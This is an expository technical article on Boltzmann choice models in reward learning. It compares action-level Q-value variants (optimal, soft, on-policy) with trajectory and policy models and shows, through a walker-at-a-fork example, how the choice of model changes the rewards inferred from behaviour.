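# Boltzmann models of human choice over Q-values and policies in reward learning

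## Reward learning and the Boltzmann choice rule

Reward learning tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. It represents what they want as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action according to how good it is for that person. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave early algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for rewards that would make it so.

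Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward is usually the shortest and most transferable description of a task, because a machine that has it can work out new behaviour when its surroundings change. This is a reason to learn the reward rather than train a machine to copy the person. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, consider a service robot that must do the same errand in buildings with different layouts. They also prove that even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, which limits how well it transfers. The remaining alternative is to write the reward by hand, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that people are bad at this.

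### States, actions and values

The standard description of a task in this field is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. It also has a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a walker reaches a fork between a road and a path. The road leads straight home and gives her a reward of 2. The path itself gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a meadow or a flooded stream. Crossing the meadow gives a reward of 5. At the stream, she can take a detour for a reward of 1 or wade across for a reward of −1. Every walk ends at home after a few steps, so the discount factor γ can be 1.

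A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to end, and its return is the (discounted) sum of its rewards. The walker has four possible trajectories: the road (return 2); the path, then the meadow (5); the path, the stream, then the detour (1); and the path, the stream, then wading (−1).

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The walker can choose the policy "take the path, and make the detour if there is a flood", but she cannot choose the meadow trajectory, because chance decides whether she gets the meadow. Her policy therefore determines a probability distribution over trajectories, in which the returns 5 and 1 each have probability 1/2. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average return over that distribution, which is 3 here. If her policy were to wade through the flood instead of making the detour, J would be 2, no better than the road.

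The value V of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return of taking that action first and following the policy afterwards, so it depends on what the person will do later. At the fork, the path has a Q-value of 3 for a walker who would make the detour and 2 for one who would wade. The optimal Q-function Q* is computed assuming perfect choices from the next step on, so it is 3 for the path and 2 for the road. The advantage of an action is its Q* minus the highest Q* in that state, so the path has an advantage of 0 and the road has an advantage of −1. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, so the road has a regret of 1.

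### The Boltzmann rule

A perfect chooser would always take the path. Real people slip, and reward learning needs a model of how they slip. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of an option c grows exponentially with its value:

P(c) = exp(β × value of c) / Σ exp(β × value of c′), with the sum over every available option c′.

β is the rationality coefficient. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one over the worse one are exp(β × the difference in value), so adding the same amount to both values doesn't change the odds. The walker's options at the fork differ by 1 in Q*. At β = 0 she picks at random. She takes the path 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2, and 99.3% at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, she approaches the perfect chooser, who always takes the path.

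The rule goes back to R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 built a theory of choice on the requirement that the odds between two options should not depend on the other options available. Economists know it as the multinomial logit model. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that the exponential is the only form that fits if there are at least three options, the odds between any two depend only on the difference in their values, and better options are always more likely to be chosen. With only two options, any increasing function of the difference would fit, which is a little awkward for the field because so much of its data consists of choices between two things.

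Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula from a different assumption, that a person settles for "good enough" and her choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. Of all the distributions over choices with that average, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about her. A larger ε means a smaller β. A walker who loses an average of 0.27 per walk at the fork has β = 1, and one who loses 0.12 has β = 2.

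Luce's requirement is known to fail when some options are near-copies of one another. Pitis gives the example of a language model with eleven equally good candidate answers, ten of which paraphrase one another. The Boltzmann rule assigns about 91% of the total probability to the paraphrases and about 9% to the other answer. The predictions therefore depend on how an analyst divides behaviour into options, even before rewards are considered.

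According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the Boltzmann rule remains the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs.

### From one choice to a belief about reward

The Boltzmann rule runs from reward to choice, and Bayes' theorem turns it round. A learner begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward function r, watches the person choose c, and updates:

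P(r given c) ∝ P(c given r) × P(r).

Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach for actions, using Q* as the value in the exponent. They kept a distribution over rewards because behaviour seldom identifies a single one. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of three others, and a high reward at any of several states would explain this behaviour equally well.

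Suppose the learner is considering two candidate reward functions for the walker. Under the first, the meadow is worth 5, as above. Under the second, she has no special liking for meadows and crossing one is worth 1, which lowers the path's Q* to 1 while the road's stays at 2. The learner thinks the two are equally likely and assumes β is 1. The walker then takes the path. That choice had a probability of 73% under the first candidate and 27% under the second, so the learner now assigns a probability of 73% to the first. If the walker takes the path again, this rises to 88%.

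If the learner had assumed β = 5, a single walk would have made it 99.3% confident in the first candidate. That confidence is justified if she really is that reliable, but if the second candidate is the true one and she took the path by a slip, the learner is now almost certain of the wrong reward. In the limit of infinite β, each choice becomes a hard constraint that rules out every reward under which some other option was better, so one slip permanently eliminates the true reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming a β that is too low mostly slows learning.

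### What choices cannot reveal about β

β and the size of the rewards enter the rule only as a product. Double every reward and halve β, and every choice probability stays where it was. Pitis calls this the β-reward scale duality. A person who takes the path on 73% of her walks may have β = 1 and a gap of 1 between the two values, or β = 0.1 and a gap of 10. She may care mildly and choose carefully, or care a great deal and choose carelessly, and no number of further walks will tell the learner which.

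Something other than the choices has to fix the scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common default is to set β to 1, so the scale of the learned reward also reflects how reliably the person chooses. In their experiments, Jeon and colleagues instead fixed the scale of the reward by allowing only reward weights of length one. Ghosal and colleagues gave the person a known reward to pursue and fitted β to the resulting choices.

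The experiments on fitting β used simulated grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. The learner was given five responses for each of four known rewards, fitted β, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. When the simulated person's responses were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β. Overestimating β was worse than underestimating it.

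*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner who uses the Q* version of the Boltzmann rule with the wrong β still recovers the right ranking of policies. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two learners have different data. The theorem assumes the learner knows the person's choice probabilities in every state, so a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had a handful of noisy responses and a fixed grid of 1,000 candidate rewards, and β determined how much weight each response received. Their setting seems much closer to practice.

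### What the person chooses

So far the walker has been choosing between two actions. Feedback comes in many other forms: a person may compare two recordings of a robot, push its arm aside, switch it off, or tell it to keep off the rug. Jeon and colleagues propose one recipe for all of these, which they call reward-rational choice. It has two ingredients besides reward. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done, whether or not anyone listed it for her. The grounding ψ maps each option in C to a distribution over the robot's trajectories, because a push or a sentence has no reward of its own while a trajectory does. The Boltzmann rule then applies to the expected reward of the grounded option (their Equation 1):

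P(c) = exp(β × E[r(ξ) under ψ(c)]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ξ) under ψ(c′)]),

where ξ is a trajectory, r(ξ) its return, and E the average.

For a comparison, C contains the two recordings, and each grounds to itself. For the off switch, C contains "press" and "do nothing". Pressing grounds to the trajectory in which the robot stops and stays still, and doing nothing grounds to the one it was about to complete. "Keep off the rug" grounds to a uniform distribution over all trajectories that avoid the rug. Averaging matters here because there are several trajectories. The rule averages their returns inside the exponential, so an option with equal chances of a return of 5 or 1 gets the same weight as one with a certain return of 3.

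Equation 1 applies to a choice of policy without modification. A policy, together with the start state and the transition probabilities, determines a distribution over trajectories, so ψ(π) can be that distribution. The expected return under it is J(π), and Equation 1 becomes P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π)). Jeon and colleagues list a similar case, in which a designer chooses a stand-in reward for a robot and ψ maps each possible stand-in to the trajectories the robot would follow if it pursued that reward. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) instead model the person as choosing the policy directly. Because the person may also randomise, there are infinitely many policies, so the sum in Equation 1 becomes an integral and the modeller has to decide how to weight policies before accounting for reward.

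Choosing an action by its Q* is harder to fit into this scheme. "Take the path" doesn't specify a distribution over trajectories, because it leaves open what happens at the stream. One could ground it to "take the path and act perfectly afterwards", whose expected return is Q*, but what counts as perfect depends on the reward. Under a candidate reward where she enjoys wading, the same action would ground to a different set of walks, whereas the grounding in Equation 1 is the same for every candidate. In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues handle this with a variant of their rule in which options ground to actions and Q*(s, a) replaces the trajectory's reward in the exponent.

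A lot of later work depends on that footnote. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration, in which a person shows how to do the task, as one choice among all possible trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues object that nobody can choose a trajectory in advance when chance affects the outcome, and they model a demonstration as a series of choices among actions. They score these actions with "soft" Q-values, which allow for further random choices later on, instead of Q*. Larian and colleagues also score demonstrated actions by Q-values, but they score trajectories in comparisons by their returns, and they call both methods reward-rational choice. The simulations in *MAVRL* (2026) generate demonstrations using exp(β × Q*) and preferences using the average reward in short segments.

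The choice of object affects the probability that the walker sets off down the path, even at the fork. The last column of the table gives this probability, using her original rewards and β = 1 in every row. The trajectory row weights each walk by the probability of the chance events in it. For simplicity, the policy row includes only the four deterministic policies.

| The person chooses | What scores the choice | Rule | Path at the fork |
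|---|---|---|---|
| a trajectory ξ | its return r(ξ) | exp(β × r(ξ)), times the probability of its chance events | 91% |
| an action a in state s | its Q-value, here Q*(s, a) | exp(β × Q*(s, a)) | 73% |
| a policy π | its expected return J(π) | exp(β × J(π)) | 65% |

The trajectory rule favours the path so strongly because it puts the full return of 5 in the exponential, without averaging it with the other possible returns, as though the walker could choose to reach the meadow. Reward learning has to infer the reward from the walk, usually without knowing which choice rule describes the walker. We therefore need to know how much the inferred reward depends on what we assume the walker is choosing.

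## Choices among actions scored by Q-values

In the action model, a person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)). To make predictions with this rule, the modeller must specify the Q-function, because an action's value depends on what the person will do later. For example, the value of taking a path that crosses a stream depends on what the walker will do if she finds the stream in flood. Researchers make three different assumptions about these later choices, and they use the term "Boltzmann-rational" for more than one of them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reserves the term for choices scored by Q*, while Pitis applies it to choices scored by soft Q-values.

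### Three assumptions about later choices

The Q* version assumes that the walker may slip now but will choose perfectly from the next step on. Its Q-values solve the ordinary Bellman equation, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over random outcomes, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The best action at the stream is the detour, worth 1, so the path is worth 3, as before.

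The soft version assumes that she will be just as random later as she is now, and it also counts having options as valuable. It replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which gives the soft Bellman equation:

Qsoft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[(1/β) log Σ exp(β × Qsoft(s′, a′))].

At β = 1 the stream is now worth log(e¹ + e⁻¹) = 1.13, slightly more than she would get by always making the detour.

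The on-policy version also assumes that she will be equally random later, but it counts only the rewards she will actually collect. It uses the Q-function of the policy π that she follows:

Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Σ π(a′ given s′) × Qπ(s′, a′)], where π(a given s) ∝ exp(β × Qπ(s, a)).

At the stream she makes the detour 88% of the time and wades 12% of the time, for an average of 0.76.

| Version | Value of the stream, β = 1 | Q-value of the path, β = 1 | Takes the path, β = 1 | Takes the path, β = 0.1 |
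|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 1 | 3 | 73% | 52% |
| Soft | 1.13 | 3.06 | 74% | 60% |
| On-policy | 0.76 | 2.88 | 71% | 51% |

The three versions differ in how adding a bad option changes the value of a state. If the detour were the only way past the stream, the stream would have a value of 1 in all three. Adding the option to wade leaves that value unchanged in the Q* version and raises it in the soft version. It lowers the value in the on-policy version because she will sometimes wade.

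At β = 1 this hardly affects the choice at the fork. At β = 0.1 the stream's soft value is 6.98, higher than the meadow's 5, even though neither option at the stream gives a reward above 1. Two nearly equal options add about (log 2)/β to the soft value, so this bonus grows as β shrinks. It also accumulates over time. If a person has two equally good options at every step, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99, her soft value is about 69 higher than her expected return. The bonus affects her choices only when some actions lead to more of it than others. As β goes to infinity, the bonus vanishes and both other versions approach Q*.

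*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) splits the soft Q-value into a part that comes from rewards and a part that comes from having options. For the path, these are 2.88 and 0.18. The reward part equals the on-policy Q-value here because the walk ends after the stream, so both versions predict the same behaviour at the stream. In longer tasks the predictions differ, because a soft chooser uses the sum of the two parts while an on-policy chooser uses only expected rewards.

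### Random choice as error

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Q* version to reward learning. They assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, so that each action is independent of earlier ones given the current state. The probability of a demonstration is then the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of its actions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses this likelihood, but also lists alternatives, including a model in which the expert chooses perfectly apart from rare deviations.

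Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator learned a slightly suboptimal policy by trial and error. The other maximised reward over a limited number of future steps. Their method recovered rewards and policies much better than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. Neither demonstrator chose by the Boltzmann rule, so the likelihood was useful even where it misdescribed the source of the errors. But the demonstrators were fairly competent, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for people who make large or systematic mistakes.

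Rawat and Rust point out that the Q* version is inconsistent because it treats each random choice as an optimisation error, yet scores the options as though no error would ever follow. A walker who wades through 12% of floods values the path as if she would never wade. One can read this as meaning either that she has a mistaken belief about herself or that she judges her opportunities correctly and makes errors only when she acts.

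A practical advantage of the Q* version is that Q* doesn't depend on β, so a learner can compute it once for each candidate reward and reuse it for every value of β. An on-policy model that LaMar proposed for educational testing in 2018 lacks this advantage. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, explain that LaMar's model treats β as a student's ability and infers it from the student's moves in an interactive task. A better student chooses better now and also has more to gain from positions that need skill later, so the analyst has to solve the whole task again for every value of β under consideration. Xu and Ji replace the separate Q-functions with a single one that all students share. In simulated games of peg solitaire, their model estimated ability more accurately than LaMar's and took much less time.

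Psychologists have used both the Q* and on-policy versions to model how people interpret one another's behaviour. In this approach, which they call inverse planning, an observer assumes that someone plans roughly rationally and infers the goal from the actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* uses an on-policy formula, since it defines the value of a state as the expected cost of reaching the goal while following the noisy policy itself.

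Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) later tested the approach more thoroughly in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through small mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The model assumed that the dot chose each move by the Boltzmann rule, with an action's value equal to its negative expected cost. It matched the ratings closely once it allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, with a best-fitting β of 2. A third experiment, on predicting future movements, favoured a model with subgoals. Because the experimenters had designed the dots' paths, the fit is evidence that observers interpret movement as if it were Boltzmann-rational, but it doesn't establish that people move that way themselves.

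*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses the Boltzmann rule with Q* to model a person simply doing a task. It predicts that a person who is teaching will instead prefer routes that help an observer tell the true goal from the alternatives. In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid towards a known goal. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, while others, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. For the two goals that a route could reveal, the teachers took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for the non-teachers. In a second experiment with coloured tiles, teachers took detours to cross safe colours and sometimes looped between them.

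The Q* version would treat such loops as mistakes. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm still learned more from the teachers' demonstrations than from the efficient ones, presumably because the loops crossed the tiles whose rewards were uncertain. People who demonstrate a task for a robot usually know they are teaching it, so such departures from the model are probably common in practice.

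### Random choice as private reasons

Economists arrived at the soft version by assuming that people always take the best action. Rawat and Rust trace it to a 1987 paper by Rust, which extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices. In this model, a person's choices look random to an observer only because she knows things about her own situation that the observer doesn't.

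Suppose the reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a private shock that the walker learns on reaching state s and the observer never sees. For example, she may have new boots today, or a stone in her boot. Rust's model assumes that each shock is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with an average of zero and a spread set by σ. It also assumes that today's shocks affect neither the next state nor the shocks she will meet there.

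Because of the second assumption, her prospects after an action don't depend on today's shocks. One number can therefore combine the observable reward with everything that follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the average value of arriving in s′ before she learns the shocks there. In state s she takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so V(s) is the average of that largest sum.

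The Gumbel distribution makes this average easy to compute. The probability that a shock is at most x is exp(−exp(−x/σ − c)), where c is a constant of about 0.577 that sets the average to zero. The largest sum is at most x only if every sum is. Since the shocks are independent, we can multiply the probabilities for the separate actions, which gives

exp(−exp(−x/σ − c) × Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)).

This is the same Gumbel curve moved to the right by σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). The original curve had an average of zero, so the average of the largest sum equals the size of the move:

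V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

Substituting this into the equation for Q gives the soft Bellman equation, with β = 1/σ.

The choice probabilities follow in the same way. Action a wins if its sum beats the best of its rivals. By the argument just given, the best rival is itself a Gumbel variable, shifted by σ log of the sum of exp(Q/σ) over the rivals. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread follows the logistic curve, so the probability that a wins is

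exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

which is the Boltzmann rule.

The shocks also explain the premium for having options. With σ = 1, the walker wades through 12% of floods, as before. When she chooses an action, its shock averages −σ log π(a given s), which is 0.13 for the detour and 2.13 for wading. Adding the reward, 1 for the detour and −1 for wading, gives 1.13 in both cases. So on days when she wades she does as well, on average, as on days when she makes the detour. Across both actions, the average shock to her choice is 0.37, which is the difference between the soft value of the stream and its on-policy value. It equals σ times the entropy of her choice, a measure of how evenly she spreads it over the options.

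The Q* and soft versions both predict that she wades across the stream 12% of the time. In the Q* version, wading is a mistake, and a companion who stopped her would spare her a loss of 2 in value each time. In the soft version, she has good reasons to wade that the companion can't see, so the companion would be overruling a good decision.

The derivation needs strong assumptions. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists adopted the Gumbel distribution and independent shocks largely because they make computation manageable. Normally distributed shocks don't give such simple formulas. Independence over time also excludes many ordinary reasons for acting. For example, a walker who hates wet boots this morning will probably still hate them at the next stream, but the model draws a new, independent shock for her there.

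### Maximum causal entropy

According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues derived the soft version in machine learning in 2010, without private shocks, by asking which policy assumes least beyond the demonstrations. Suppose the learner describes each walk by features, such as the number of meadows crossed or streams waded. Many policies would produce the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest causal entropy, which adds up the randomness in the person's actions but not in the environment. The optimisation gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum acts as the reward. The resulting policy is the Boltzmann rule applied to soft Q-values.

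*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the computation for tasks with a fixed last step. At that step, an action's soft Q-value is its reward, and the learner works backwards from there with the soft Bellman equation. It then computes the average features the resulting policy would produce and compares them with those in the demonstrations. If the walker crosses more meadows than predicted, the learner raises the weight on meadows. Rawat and Rust note that these adjustments are the same as those for fitting the soft choice model by maximum likelihood. They also report that an earlier version of the method, fitted to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing.

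The shock model and the entropy model assign the same probability to every choice, so more observations of the walker can't reveal whether she acts on private reasons or likes to spread her choices. Rawat and Rust find the entropy model odd as an account of people, since it isn't clear why anyone would care about the entropy of her own policy. They mention Matejka and McKay's alternative, in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information before a choice. That result covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would require a model of how the person's beliefs change as she learns.

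### Pitis's axioms

Pitis derives the soft version from principles about how an agent should value its options. Standard expected utility theory seems to rule this version out, because its independence axiom implies that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes. If the walker's choice at the stream were a lottery between the detour and wading, it would be worth 0.76, and the soft value of 1.13 would be a mistake. Pitis answers that choice differs from chance because someone who makes a choice could still do something else, whereas chance imposes an outcome.

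Pitis's first axiom applies expected utility theory only to lotteries over fixed plans, in which the environment supplies all the randomness. The second, dynamic consistency, requires that when two plans begin with the same action, the agent prefers one exactly when it prefers what follows the action in that plan. Together, the two axioms give a Bellman equation for fixed plans. He then assumes that the same averaging over chance applies when the agent reaches a state where it will choose again.

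The third axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Its part about policies requires the odds between two actions to depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. Its part about values requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. The fourth axiom, monotonicity, requires that a better action have a higher probability and that improving an action never reduce the value of having the choice.

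If the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their Q-values, and there are at least three actions, then the odds must be exponential in that difference. Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing an action over one whose Q-value is lower by d. Suppose a's Q-value is higher than b's by d₁, and b's is higher than c's by d₂. The odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). Only exponentials satisfy this if better actions are always more likely.

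With only two actions there is no such chain, so other curves also meet the conditions. For example, the probability of the better action could be the standard normal cumulative probability at the difference d, which gives odds of 5.3 when d is 1 and 43 when d is 2. This curve fails once there is a third action. If a is better than b by 1 and b is better than c by 1, the chain requires odds of 5.3 × 5.3 = 28 between a and c, but the curve gives 43.

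A similar argument determines the value of a choice. Pitis builds a set of three actions by adding them one at a time and requires the total value to be the same in either order. This leaves only one possible relation between an action's probability and the value lost by removing it:

probability = 1 − exp(−β × value lost).

At the stream with β = 1, removing the option to wade reduces the soft value from 1.13 to 1, while removing the detour reduces it to −1. The formula gives wading a probability of 12% and the detour 88%. Adding up such losses gives the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which turns the Bellman equation into the soft Bellman equation.

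The other two versions each violate an axiom about values. In the Q* version, removing any action except the best doesn't change the value, yet those actions have different probabilities, so the value lost by removing an action can't determine its probability. The on-policy version violates monotonicity, since raising the reward for wading from −1 to −0.5 makes the walker wade more often and lowers the value of the stream from 0.76 to 0.73.

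Pitis offers the axioms as norms for designing agents and contrasts this with Luce's aim of describing human choice, so his argument is not evidence that people choose by soft Q-values. He also calls the axiom linking probability to lost value a strong assumption, and much of his result depends on it. He takes it as a premise that choosing is valuable and does not derive this from the axioms. Some real people may violate the axioms because their value falls when they gain a tempting bad option, and the on-policy version describes such people better.

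### Near-duplicate options

The condition on odds has a well-known weakness, which Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. It treats every listed option as a separate alternative, even when some are practically the same. This is why the ten paraphrases in Pitis's example together get 91% of the probability and the one distinct answer gets 9%. The private-shock derivation fails here too, because it gives each paraphrase an independent shock, even though a reason for liking one paraphrase would usually be a reason for liking them all. The paraphrased answer therefore gets ten chances at a high shock, while the distinct answer gets one.

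Duplicate options can mislead a learner about reward. Suppose a person chooses among eleven options, one distinct answer and ten paraphrases of another, and has no preference between the two underlying answers. She picks the distinct answer half the time and each paraphrase 5% of the time. A learner that applies the Boltzmann rule to all eleven options with β = 1 infers that the distinct answer is worth log 10, or about 2.3, more than each paraphrase, because she chooses it ten times as often. Pitis cites 2023 work by Xu and colleagues showing a related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where reward models can misrank answers if one category contains many near-duplicates.

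In the soft version, duplicates also change earlier choices. Suppose an analyst records the walker's detour as two options, one along each bank, both worth 1. The soft value of the stream rises from 1.13 to 1.76, and the predicted share of walks that take the path rises from 74% to 80%. The Q* prediction stays at 73%, because listing the best option twice doesn't change the maximum.

The usual remedy is McFadden's nested logit model, which groups similar options into nests. Within nest k, the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule with coefficient β_k. She chooses between nests by their soft values:

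P(nest k) ∝ exp(μ × (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k × Q(a))), with the sum over the options in the nest.

The coefficient μ controls how strongly differences in value affect the choice between nests. If μ equals every β_k, the formula reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann rule. If μ is smaller than β_k, similar options take probability mainly from each other. With ten equally good paraphrases in one nest and the distinct answer in another, the odds in favour of the paraphrases are 10^(μ/β_k) to 1. Their combined probability is 91% when μ equals β_k and 76% when μ is half of β_k, and it approaches 50% as the ratio goes to zero.

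Nesting keeps the condition on odds within each group but drops it between groups. Someone has to decide which options belong together and estimate the extra coefficients. Eleven written answers may be easy to sort, but a robot arm has a continuous range of movements with no obvious boundaries between groups. Pitis suggests a test that doesn't require grouping in advance, which is to add or remove other actions and check whether the odds between two given actions change. If they do, the plain Boltzmann rule is wrong for that set of options, whichever Q-function it uses. He knows of no work that has yet built nested choice into reinforcement learning from human feedback.

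## Why action and trajectory models infer different rewards

The action model and the trajectory model can predict different behaviour from the same reward. Inverting each model with Bayes' theorem can therefore give different rewards for the same behaviour. The difference comes from the number of ways to continue after an action and the role of chance in what follows.

Two small tasks, both with β = 1 and no discounting, separate these sources. In the first, the walker can go home by a road that leads straight there or by a lane that leads to a junction, from which two footpaths go home. All three routes have the same return. In the second, she chooses between a safe option with a return of 0 and a gamble that returns +2 or −2 with equal probability.

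| Model | Takes the road | Takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 33% | 79% |
| Action, Q* | 50% | 50% |
| Action, on-policy | 50% | 50% |
| Action, soft | 33% | 50% |

The soft version agrees with the trajectory model about the routes and with the other action models about the gamble.

### Counting routes

In the trajectory model, three routes with equal returns have equal weights, so the walker takes each a third of the time. In the Q* version, she first chooses between the road and the lane. The lane's value is that of the best route behind it, which equals the road's, so she takes each half the time. At the junction she splits evenly between the two footpaths, so each is taken on 25% of her walks. The soft version adds log 2 to the value of the junction because it has two equally good options. This makes the lane twice as likely as the road, and each route again has a probability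 of one third.

Suppose the walker follows the Q* version but the learner assumes the trajectory model. The learner sees her on the road twice as often as on either footpath. Under the trajectory model, only a difference in return can produce this pattern, so the learner infers that the road is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than each footpath. The error grows with the number of routes behind the lane. If the lane led through ten forks in a row to 1,024 routes, the road would seem worth about 6.9 more than each of them.

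The opposite mistake is also possible. If the walker is equally likely to take each of the three routes but the learner assumes the Q* version, the learner sees her take the lane twice as often as the road and concludes that the best footpath is worth 0.69 more than the road. More data would only make the learner more confident in either error.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a three-route example like this one to argue against modelling action choice with Q*. In such a model, a route competes for probability only with the alternatives at each fork, not with routes that branched off earlier. The paper identifies this as label bias, a problem already known in statistical models for labelling sequences.

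In the Q* version, therefore, the best route need not be the most likely one. Suppose both footpaths are improved, so that each is worth 0.5 more than the road. The Q* version predicts that the walker will take the road 38% of the time and each footpath 31%, so her most common route is the worst of the three. The trajectory model predicts 23% for the road and 38% for each footpath. Ziebart and colleagues also point out that the Q* version's probabilities change on the return trip. If the three routes are equally good and all begin at the walker's front door, it has her take each a third of the time on the way out, although the map is the same in both directions.

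These objections are strong if the walker chooses a whole route from a map, but weaker if she decides at each fork as she reaches it. Someone who sees a road and a lane, and knows only that both lead home in about the same time, might well choose each equally often. Whether people give weight to the number of routes is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how well they know the area.

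Near-duplicates distort the trajectory model's predictions too. If the two footpaths are opposite edges of the same track, the model still reduces the road's probability from a half to a third. Jeon and colleagues warn that when a person hasn't been given a list of options, a learner may guess wrongly which ones she was choosing from, and that this can make the inferred reward worse. On the private-shock account, the second footpath should count as a separate option only if the walker might find, on reaching the junction, that it suits her better that day.

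An experimenter could test whether people count routes by adding a third, equally good footpath. The Q* version predicts no change at the first fork, while the trajectory model and the soft version predict that the road's share will fall from 33% to 25%.

In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS data collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, which they divided into about 13,000 trips. After discarding trips that were too short, noisy or circular, they fitted the models to a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

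| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Action, Q* | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Trajectory | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The "nearly 80%" that Rawat and Rust report for this experiment is thus a share of distance. The trajectory model predicted almost the entire route for only about half of the trips. It also gave the drivers' actual routes a higher average log probability than the action model did (−6.85 versus −7.91). If these are natural logarithms, a typical route was about 2.9 times as probable under the trajectory model.

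This is modest evidence against the Q* version, but it doesn't show that drivers choose whole routes in advance. The researchers treated the road network as deterministic, so a driver who chose turn by turn using soft Q-values would produce the same probabilities as the trajectory model, given the same set of routes. They also fitted the trajectory model to a limited set of reasonably good routes, to save time and limit loops. Excluding bad routes leaves more probability for the good ones, which may explain some of the trajectory model's advantage in log probability.

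### Optimism about chance

All three Q-functions average the gamble's two outcomes to 0, the same value as the safe option, so the walker gambles half the time. The trajectory model exponentiates each return before weighting it by its probability. The safe option gets a weight of e⁰ = 1 and the gamble gets ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76, so she gambles 79% of the time. In this model, the gamble is equivalent to a guaranteed return of log 3.76, or about 1.33.

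If she actually gambles half the time, she gambles less often than the trajectory model predicts. A learner that knows the payoffs and assumes this model fits her choices by adding 1.33 to the value of the safe option. She then appears to care about safety for its own sake, although she is indifferent between the two options.

The error is worse if the learner has to infer the payoffs too. In the data, she takes the safe option half the time, wins a quarter of the time and loses a quarter of the time. The trajectory model fits these frequencies perfectly if all three outcomes have the same return, so the learner infers that she likes losing as much as winning. This happens because the model treats her losses as something she chose. A learner using any of the action models would infer only that the gamble's average payoff equals the safe return, which is true.

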